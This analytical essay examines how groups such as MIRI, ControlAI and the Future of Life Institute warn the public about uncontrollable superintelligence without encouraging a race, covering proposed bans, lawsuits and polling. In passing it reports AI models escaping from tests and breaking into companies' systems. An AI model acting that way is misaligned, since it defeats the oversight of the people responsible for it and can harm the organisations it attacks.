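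MIRI's hiring notice of December 2025 described a team that would put its view in front of "as many eyes as possible", perhaps through TikTok videos or a television script. The team would also list common confusions and test comparisons until it found one that cleared up each confusion. By March 2026, according to MIRI (2026), the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

The money came partly from new donors. A fundraiser in December 2025 raised $3.4 million, a little over half of its target, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports later gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI's total spending had not changed much with its strategy. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. Its central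 estimate for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach.

In the first half of 2026 MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others in which Yudkowsky appears. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says this is more than a typical documentary earns in its whole run, but that the film hadn't reached a critical mass. The same post introduces AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who don't worry about extinction will come for the other subjects and then listen to what it says about extinction.

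That plan seems slightly at odds with Soares's argument against substituting safer topics for the real worry, but the two are consistent if the writers give their honest views on jobs and privacy and don't pretend that these are their main concern. Still, a reader who subscribes for news about jobs may never reach the argument about control, and will meanwhile see many stories about how capable AI has become.

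### What other groups did

The Future of Life Institute had gone to the public nine months before MIRI announced its change of course. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. It described a race to build minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". This is close to the uncontrollability message, and the phrase "not even their creators" applies it to every laboratory. The same sentence describes the minds as "ever more powerful", but anyone who reads to the end learns that the power belongs to nobody. The institute has since gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence.

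ControlAI combines its private briefings of lawmakers with publicity. In 2025 it worked on 14 videos with online creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them. It also offers tools for writing to politicians, which people in Britain and the United States had used to send more than 160,000 messages. It did this with fewer than 15 staff, about the size of MIRI's communications team. It wants to grow a great deal. PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* reports that the group thinks it needs $50 million a year for a much better chance of an international ban within a few years.

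ControlAI's favourite phrase, "a national security threat", is less clear than the wording of the 2023 letter. Its *2025 Impact report* describes a coalition that recognizes superintelligence as such a threat. A reader who sees only that phrase could think the threat is somebody else's superintelligence. ControlAI's page about the United States makes this misreading less likely by referring to "global and national security risks" and asking for a worldwide prohibition.

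Max Winga, who works on messaging at ControlAI, recommends a plainer answer when someone asks whether a ban would hurt the economy or relations with Washington. He suggests summarizing the various positions fairly, then saying that uncontrolled superintelligence is the worst possible outcome, so everyone gains by preventing it. This answer keeps the conversation away from who is ahead, but it works only if the listener already accepts that their own country's system would be uncontrolled too.

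PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, holds the kind of street protests that MIRI decided to leave to others. Its audience is anyone willing to turn up, write to a politician or read a placard. Its name is a call for a pause that doesn't mention how powerful AI is or who might win, so it contains little to tempt an ambitious passer-by. The name also gives no reason for a pause, so the protesters have to explain that themselves.

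A separate campaign, Stop the AI Race, organized a march in San Francisco in March 2026, at which Soares planned to speak. The campaign asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major laboratory did the same. The demand suits a stag hunt, and because no laboratory would have to pause alone, the marchers can admit that there is a race.

### Whether MIRI was trying to hide the prize

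The new strategy can be read as an attempt to warn people without tempting them. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) fits that reading well, because "anyone" includes the reader's own country and nobody can collect a prize after everyone has died. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the outcome would be the same for "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that used present methods. A publisher's summary of the book calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb", which is still a weapon, but one that few readers will want to hold.

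But MIRI did not give this as a reason for going public. Bourgon attributed the change to the slow progress of research and new interest among politicians and the public. Duleba attributed the tone to the lack of candour elsewhere, the public's weariness with politics and the size of MIRI's request. Neither wrote that talk of advantage might encourage a race.

Duleba's decision about demonstrations is good evidence of whether MIRI was trying to avoid advertising a prize. A video of an AI breaking into a bank would show a general what he could do with one, which would be an obvious reason for such an organization not to make it. Duleba instead wrote that demonstrations didn't suit MIRI's strengths, and that by the time anyone could show the most worrying abilities it would be too late. She said that MIRI appreciated and supported other people's efforts to make them.

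MIRI's strategy documents also describe superintelligence as something worth having one day. Bourgon wanted a halt to last until people understood these systems far better and could secure them so that they "can't fall into the hands of malicious or incautious actors". That is close to talk of the "wrong hands", which leads listeners to consider who should have the technology instead. Duleba wrote in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". She meant a benefit to humanity after a long delay, not a victory for whoever hurried, but an ambitious reader could still quote her to justify hurrying.

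The change of course removed one kind of prize from MIRI's own plans. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in an alignment-based solution to the spread of general AI than in a treaty. Presumably somebody would have had to build an aligned system and use it to keep others from building dangerous ones, so it mattered who built one first. Once MIRI stopped believing that anyone would solve alignment in time, it had no reason to want anybody to win, and it could say so without reservation.

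So the idea that MIRI chose its message to avoid advertising a prize is a later interpretation. The wording may have that effect, but MIRI was bluntly stating what it believed. A group that thought control was merely difficult couldn't honestly use the title.

### Many strangers or a few acquaintances

A year before Bourgon's announcement, Karnofsky had advised people to do nearly the opposite. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he wrote that he wasn't excited about "blasting around hyper-simplified messages". He gave "AI development should be illegal!" as an example of a message that could do more harm than good, and MIRI now asks for something close to that.

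His first reason was that the problem is complicated and some of its least intuitive details are crucial, so the version that is easiest to agree with tends to leave out what matters. Another was that shouting can make people associate an important idea with being annoying. He also expected repeated contact with friends or regular readers to work better than viral posts, unless the writer was skilled enough to convey subtle ideas in a viral post.

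Karnofsky thought that having no efforts to raise awareness would be worse, even if it meant more time before dangerous AI arrived, because hardly anyone would know about the major risks and no community would be working on them.

MIRI had an answer to most of this. Patient explanation is slow, and MIRI believed that there might be only a few years left. A treaty would need the support of many politicians who know nobody in the field, and of voters who have never heard of it. Twenty years of alignment research would have been hard to summarize, but MIRI thought that its case had become easy to explain. Its 2024 end-of-year update said that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe if people built it before they were ready, and that "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it".

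Karnofsky and MIRI disagree less than it seems, because both reject the vague warning that AI could harm society. Karnofsky feared that a simple message would leave out why the builder is in danger too. MIRI's title is very simple but includes that point, so it avoids the mistake made by the friend in his story. It does less to address his other concerns, because someone who has read only the title knows what MIRI concludes but couldn't defend that conclusion for two minutes against a confident engineer, and may well find the title annoying.

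Even MIRI's longer explanations have drawn complaints about simplification. In a comment on *The Problem*, a reader objected that MIRI's case relies on AI improving very fast and that its arguments for this are unsound. The reader thought the likelihood of a takeover would be much harder to judge if people had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before it became obviously superintelligent. The reader would have been less critical if MIRI had concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and our survival uncertain. MIRI believes something stronger, so it couldn't simply soften its conclusion, but it could have explained why some reasonable people are more hopeful.

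ControlAI's results allow a rough comparison between emailing politicians and meeting them. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and estimates that the emails alone won over about five to ten supporters in Parliament, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Nearly half of the people ControlAI met in person signed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to emails, because a lawmaker who agrees to a meeting is probably more sympathetic to begin with. Emails also take almost no effort to send, and receiving many of them may help persuade a lawmaker to accept a meeting.

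The mass campaign probably does most of its good by leading to conversations. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on the EA Forum, describes building political will as moving the people who set, enforce and explain policy up a series of steps, one person at a time. According to the post, the typical senior policymaker begins a first meeting below the lowest step. A policymaker who has seen the book on a bestseller list may start a little higher, and members of Congress have told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking.

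MIRI has moved some way towards Karnofsky's position. After the book came out, its staff noticed that people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted. For 2026 it planned to produce less new material and give more help to people who were warning their own audiences. ControlAI's work with video makers follows the same idea, and Winga thinks that most worried experts should persuade existing influencers rather than try to become influencers. Someone who watches the same presenter every week has a kind of relationship with him, and Karnofsky counted regular followers among the people worth talking to. The drawback is that the presenter chooses the words. He may know little about the dispute over control, and may focus on AI's abilities because they make better viewing.

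### How little anyone can measure

MIRI has been open about not knowing which of its efforts work. Duleba wrote in 2024 that "it's hard to measure the effectiveness of these various channels", and gave this as the reason for trying all of them. She asked supporters to report what happened when they showed people MIRI's material, not just what they thought might happen. Three months after the book appeared, MIRI still considered it too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It wanted to hire an analyst to find out which messages confused people or didn't help. When donors asked how to judge its plans for 2026, a staff member replied that MIRI meant to try new things, so its past work, apart from the book, offered little guidance.

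MIRI saw promising signs in more press mentions of rogue superintelligence, better conversations with policymakers, and friends and strangers who seemed more aware of the issue. Apart from a survey at a talk Soares gave at Harvard, these are mostly impressions from people who hoped for good news. They also don't distinguish listeners who want everyone to stop from those who have decided that their own country must hurry.

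Other events would have raised awareness anyway. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #185* (2026) says that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that the resignation turned this into an avalanche. By then, models had also broken into real companies' systems, and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. MIRI wrote that autumn that the global conversation on AI had begun. Its book may have helped people voice fears they already had, but nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

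Brad Sherman, a member of Congress, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. The next month he announced a bill in a statement that referred to the book. He began with "Whoever leads in AI may lead this century" and then asked what would happen if AI itself was in control. He complained that the country was spending trillions on making AI more powerful and almost nothing on keeping it controllable. Sherman had plainly understood the danger, but he still began with the prize, and his complaint suggests that more money could buy control. MIRI welcomed the bill as a good sign but repeated that countries would have to act together.

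## Asking for a prohibition

A warning often leaves the listener to work out what to do about the danger. The friend in Karnofsky's story decided to help people he liked build AI first, and the speaker had suggested nothing else. If the speaker had asked him to support a worldwide ban, he could have acted on the warning without taking a side in the race.

The message "nobody should build it" applies to rival countries too. Someone who hears that his own country should hold back will ask who is going to build it instead. A ban on everyone addresses that concern, provided he believes that governments could enforce it.

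A demand for a ban doesn't explain the danger. Most governments have outlawed nerve gas, which works for whoever owns it, and a listener who hears only that superintelligence should be banned may assume it is the same kind of weapon. The listener also needs to hear that the builders of superintelligence would lose control of it.

### What the proposals would stop

MIRI asks the major powers to shut down "frontier" AI development everywhere. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced systems of the day, so the request would stop ordinary commercial work on next year's models as well as any attempt at superintelligence. In the meantime, MIRI wants an "off-switch" that includes international rules on computing power, strong enough to let governments halt any dangerous project.

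Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would stop less. He wants to "close the gates" to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system with only one or two of these properties could go ahead. He proposes four measures:

- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run models.
- Governments would set hard caps on both.
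- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited and controllable systems would have some protection.
- The most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them, and weaker ones would face lighter rules.

The cap on running models follows from his argument about speed.

The first phase of ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would then build international institutions to hold rivals to the agreement, and people would work towards very powerful AI under human control only after that.

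The best-known request is also the shortest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions that must hold before anyone lifts it:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of the other signatories, including Bengio, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, may be the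 most persuasive signatory for the listeners who worried Karnofsky most.

The Statement has 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. The Statement's own site has shown a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That total is probably an earlier count.

It's hard to tell from a signature why someone signed the Statement. Its introduction lists loss of control alongside economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, so someone could sign out of fear for their job. In the demand itself, only the word "controllably" implies that builders might not control what they build, and neither the introduction nor the demand mentions that the builders would be in danger too.

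In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would bar any person or company from developing or deploying a superintelligence, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Other advanced AI would be on hold until the agency had written safety rules.

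| Proposal | What would stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's strategy | The most advanced AI, worldwide | Once people know how to build smarter-than-human systems safely |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Systems that match the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Once humanity has the science and the institutions to do it safely, and chooses to |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | After 20 years, with international institutions in place |
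| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; after new federal rules for the rest |

### Postponing the prize

Only the last of these proposals would prohibit superintelligence permanently. The others would delay it, which is compatible with seeing it as a prize. In the footnote that calls never building such systems "tragic", MIRI says it wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely". Aguirre allows that people may eventually choose to create systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". In endorsing the Statement, Bengio describes what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence".

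The Statement's conditions are strictly a minimum, since the wording "not lifted before" leaves open whether the ban should end once both are met. People who repeat the demand tend to drop this distinction. Hardin's announcement describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", Roussel and colleagues also write "until", and Mowshowitz titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, went further and said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a call to require adequate safety measures.

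An ambitious reader could take all this as advice to prepare. If the ban ends once somebody shows how to control a superintelligence, whoever finds the method first may also be the first to build one. A government that expected the ban to last 20 years would have reason to keep its chips and researchers ready. Aguirre's version discourages this more than the others because he wants humanity as a whole to decide, rather than companies and nations in a race. A speaker who asks for a temporary ban could add that it should end for everybody at once, under shared rules, so that nobody gains a head start by preparing.

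Postponement has the advantage of matching most of these people's belief that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. A permanent ban needs a stronger argument, and Sanders hasn't really given one. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control, society shouldn't let them go further. That is a reason to stop them now, but it doesn't show that nobody should ever try again. In practice the difference may be small, because a later Congress could repeal a permanent ban.

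### Tool AI as a substitute

People find it easier to give something up if they get something else in return. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark offers "tool AI", which he defines as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with it, and thinks it can supply almost everything people now hope to get from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and better teaching. He also counts today's military AI as a tool, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

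Tegmark wants general AI to wait for approval, as new drugs do. Its developers would have to show quantitatively that it is safe, as other industries do for their products. A jet engine must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor must have a similarly small chance of melting down in a year. For technologies that could cause a pandemic, safety standards apply to development as well as sale, and he would treat general AI the same way. Nobody knows how to calculate the risk of a general AI, so the pause could be long, but Tegmark says a wait of a couple of decades would be worthwhile.

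He expects each government to adopt these standards for its own sake, much as it already tests its own medicines. America and China would then have a reason to coordinate and to press other countries to follow, along the lines of *A Narrow Path*. He believes both would end up far richer than either could by ruling the planet.

This changes the tone of a warning considerably. A politician who supports a ban can also name something they favour, as Casar did when he spoke of "medical breakthroughs" at the launch of his bill. A country that benefits from its tools also has more to lose from an uncontrolled AI.

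Tool AI is less useful as a substitute to someone who wants to dominate rivals, because the rivals can have the tools too. Supporters sometimes appeal to such people anyway. Aguirre writes that secure tools could be "a true source of defense as well as national power", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement, included national security among his reasons for wanting AI tools. This language reintroduces competition, but over systems that people control.

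Tegmark's plan also leaves a commercial prize, since a company that proved its general AI safe could make "great profits". He intends this as an incentive to research how to control AI. It might equally encourage a company to persuade itself, and then a regulator, that it had succeeded.

The main objection to tool AI is that nobody can enforce the line between a tool and a superintelligence. This is partly because Tegmark defines a tool as AI that we can control, so a general who trusts his engineers will call their superintelligence a tool. Tegmark's comparison with drugs helps, because a drug company can't get a product approved just by being confident in it.

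It is also hard to decide whether a prohibition should cover a system that people use in several ways. Many people use Claude as a tool, but it is a general model that can also act by itself, and versions of it have broken into real companies' systems. Tegmark expected the first general AI to be a language model connected to memory and other software. Someone could therefore turn a permitted tool into a forbidden system by adding parts. Aguirre says people can combine tools into sophisticated systems and still oversee them, but a hurried developer could leave out the oversight.

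Sanders and Casar's definition shows how hard it is to draft a prohibition. They count a system as a superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. That is a much lower threshold than greatly exceeding humans in almost every domain. Axios notes that Sanders announced his plans on the day that OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A court that accepted Brockman's assessment and applied this definition could conclude that OpenAI had already built a banned system.

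According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons or modify their own functions. A broad ban is harder to evade, but it might cover many systems that people now treat as tools, which would make the ban less attractive.

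Aguirre avoids some of this by proposing a limit on computing power, which inspectors can measure. A cap is crude, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to do more with the same number of chips. Still, a rough limit can work. Countries set speed limits even though cars don't become dangerous at exactly 70 miles an hour.

### China, cheating and the word "illegal"

The most common objection to a ban is that it would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

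It would be an advantage only if China could control what it built. If China couldn't, the resulting disaster would reach America too. MIRI therefore asks for a worldwide halt rather than an American one. In the race models, a country that stops alone removes only a little of the danger unless the other follows its example.

This objection applies more strongly to Sanders and Casar, because their ban and pause would begin in the United States while diplomats sought an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without a treaty. He replied that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair complaint about self-regulation, but it doesn't address what to do about China.

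Sanders gave a better answer in an interview for Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, where he recalled that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev. The example shows that rivals who distrust each other can agree on limits, but such an agreement also needs a president who wants one. The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

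Sanders and Casar would use export controls as well as treaties to prevent superintelligence abroad. A Chinese official could therefore see their bill as an American attempt to keep the lead, as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan.

Another objection is that nobody could check whether a rival was obeying the ban. Roussel and colleagues, who defend a moratorium, accept that it could be impractical if compliance is too hard to verify. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips that the largest models need. Governments could require those companies to build limits into the chips, similar to the security features in a phone.

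This would make a very large project hard to run in secret. It would do less about chips that companies have already sold, or about a country that learned to make its own. A count of computations also doesn't show what they were for, so some cheating would probably go unnoticed. A government that expected to lose control of a secret superintelligence would have little reason to cheat, so the uncontrollability message would help enforce a ban, though the governments most tempted to cheat would be the ones that didn't believe it.

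The conditions for lifting a ban would be hard to check too. The Statement doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Specialists disagree so widely about the danger that a government could easily find experts to support its position, whether it wanted to resume development or keep the ban.

Even people who would accept a ban may dislike loud calls for one. Karnofsky's example of a harmful slogan, "AI development should be illegal!", covers far more than most proposed bans do. Anyone who uses AI at work will hear it as a threat to take AI away. Supporters of a ban can avoid most of this reaction by saying "superintelligence" instead of "AI" and mentioning the tools that people would keep.

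MIRI writes in its strategy that it wants to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable. It thinks it helps to have its measures discussed even if they aren't universally popular.

The evidence on this is mixed. The Statement used the word "prohibition" and still attracted people who agree on little else. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal, declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's bill when they presented it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Seven weeks later the Alliance joined a lawsuit to stop five companies from developing new models, so it was evidently willing to ask for a halt. It may have objected to the bill's details, or changed its mind.

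Sanders and Casar compare the prison term they propose with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This shows how serious they are, but it could also mislead listeners by likening superintelligence to a weapon that its owner controls.

### How far the demand has travelled

In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both the Statement and the 2023 letter on giant AI experiments in a draft bill that would have halted construction of new AI data centres. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban in September, several employees of AI companies were ready to support it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances may improve because Democrats won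 control in the November elections, although only the party's progressive wing has taken up the idea so far. In Britain, Sobel's bill would also prevent the development of superintelligence.

Most other requests that autumn were milder. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call and asked for practical solutions. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Such a limit is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, though it would block the route to superintelligence that many people expect developers to take.

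On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits cite the incidents in which models escaped from tests, and warnings from Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilization. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that the companies can't prevent their AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

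This is close to the uncontrollability message, and the legal setting suits it. The complaint treats advanced AI as an unsafe product, and a maker's inability to make its product safe gives nobody a reason to race for it. The plaintiffs didn't keep to this message entirely. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) goes on to mention systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks", which some governments would like to have. A victory would also bind only five American companies, so the objection about China applies fully.

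States have also gone to court. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued the company, mainly over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

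*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three further proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would regulate advanced AI without prohibiting superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would do | Prohibition or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence for good and pause other advanced AI until a regulator has rules | Prohibition, with regulation of the rest |
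| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Stop five companies from developing new models | Prohibition, for those companies |
| Eight states' lawsuits | Stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can align them | Conditional prohibition |
| Florida's motion | Stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight | Regulation, through a court |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards | Regulation |
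| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Regulation |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Regulation |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes nearest to a prohibition. It would let the federal centre that tests AI models limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. A legislator could therefore vote to block a likely path to superintelligence without supporting an explicit ban or accepting that nobody could control superintelligence. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into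 force.

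## Testing whether an audience heard danger or power

A legislator's vote on one of these bills doesn't show whether he has understood the warning about control. Asking people helps, but most surveys about AI warnings measure only how worried they are. The friend in Karnofsky's story might well have told a pollster he had become more worried about AI, because he now feared that the wrong people would build it first.

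Suppose a talk raises the share of its audience who are very concerned about AI from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share who want their country to be first to superintelligence from 30% to 40%. An organizer who asked only about concern would think the talk had succeeded. To notice the problem, he would have to ask separately about racing, which few researchers have done.

### Worried people who want to win

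Many people fear AI and also want their country to lead in it. In autumn 2025, the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute. Of those surveyed, 59% considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to. The same people answered both questions, so at least a quarter of them must have given both answers.

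The survey also included 16 questions about what AI can already do. People who answered more of them correctly were more worried about control and also more sympathetic to competition:

| Knowledge of current AI | Competing with other countries is a good reason to develop superhuman AI | AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53% | 52% |
| Moderate | 58% | 66% |
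| High | 65% | 77% |

This doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people want to race. The best-informed group was older and better educated than the least-informed group. The least-informed group also gave lower ratings to most of the reasons on both sides, perhaps because more of its members had no opinion. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports something similar after controlling for sex, education and age. People more familiar with AI thought it more important for America to lead, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see an opportunity in the technology. People who avoid talking about strategic advantage are trying not to encourage that reaction.

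In the RAND survey, 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Yet Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until somebody proves it safe, and that only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said never and 34% who would accept it once people had confirmed they could control it.

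These majorities needn't contradict each other. RAND asked about leadership in "AI development and use", and someone can want their country to have the best medical software without wanting it to build a superintelligence. Others may want America to lead because they think it would be more careful than China. A speaker would need to know which of these views the audience holds, and neither survey shows that.

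The wish to lead may also be milder than RAND's 72% suggests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Pew's answer options were words and RAND's were numbers, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. Republicans were much keener than Democrats, by 54% to 34%. Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is. People who believe their country is behind may take a warning about strategic advantage as a call to catch up.

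When pollsters make people choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead, most choose the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules even if that meant possibly losing America's lead, although most voters in a survey by the same firm a year earlier had also supported keeping the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a survey for a coalition of artists and other creative workers likewise found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology.

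Reminding people of a rival can still change many minds. America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", asked Americans twice whether they preferred to limit rapid AI development or let it go ahead. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred to let it go ahead. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the figures were 50% and 33%. Nobody answered twice without the reminder, so asking again may explain some of the 14-point rise in support for letting development go ahead. Even so, the result is the clearest sign in these polls that talk of who will lead makes people more willing to accept rapid development.

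Most of this evidence is American. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations whose features varied at random. People chose regulations that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points, but in China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States and China, the two countries that would most need to agree on international rules. Americans showed no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules.

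### Warnings that raise concern

Experiments have shown fairly consistently that warnings make people more concerned. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, about AI's immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms, according to the result quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

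The title of that post should worry anyone who hopes that fear of losing control will replace fear of losing to China. If worries about AI add to one another, a listener can leave a talk more afraid of both. But Hoes and Gilardi studied a different pair of worries, so their result doesn't settle whether these two add to each other.

An experiment in May 2024 tested longer messages on more than 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, some read one on its benefits, and the rest read only a definition. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by about two-thirds of a point and raised support for federal regulation by about a fifth of a point. The article on benefits raised support for development by only a quarter of a point. The length of a message may also matter. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who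 read a single sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported its development, compared with 58% of those who received no message.

Lower support for developing AI does not rule out wanting to race. The question was about AI development in general, and someone who wants less of it everywhere may still insist that his country stay ahead of its rivals. The article on risks also covered everyday harms, such as children who never learn to write and more personal surveillance. Few of these would make an official want AI for his own side, as a description of superintelligence might.

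Two other studies used material much closer to the uncontrollability message. In an EA Forum post, Wilson describes a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence based on Cotra's comparison with a child who inherits a company. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson relied on people to judge how much their own views had changed, and readers often know what answer a researcher is hoping for.

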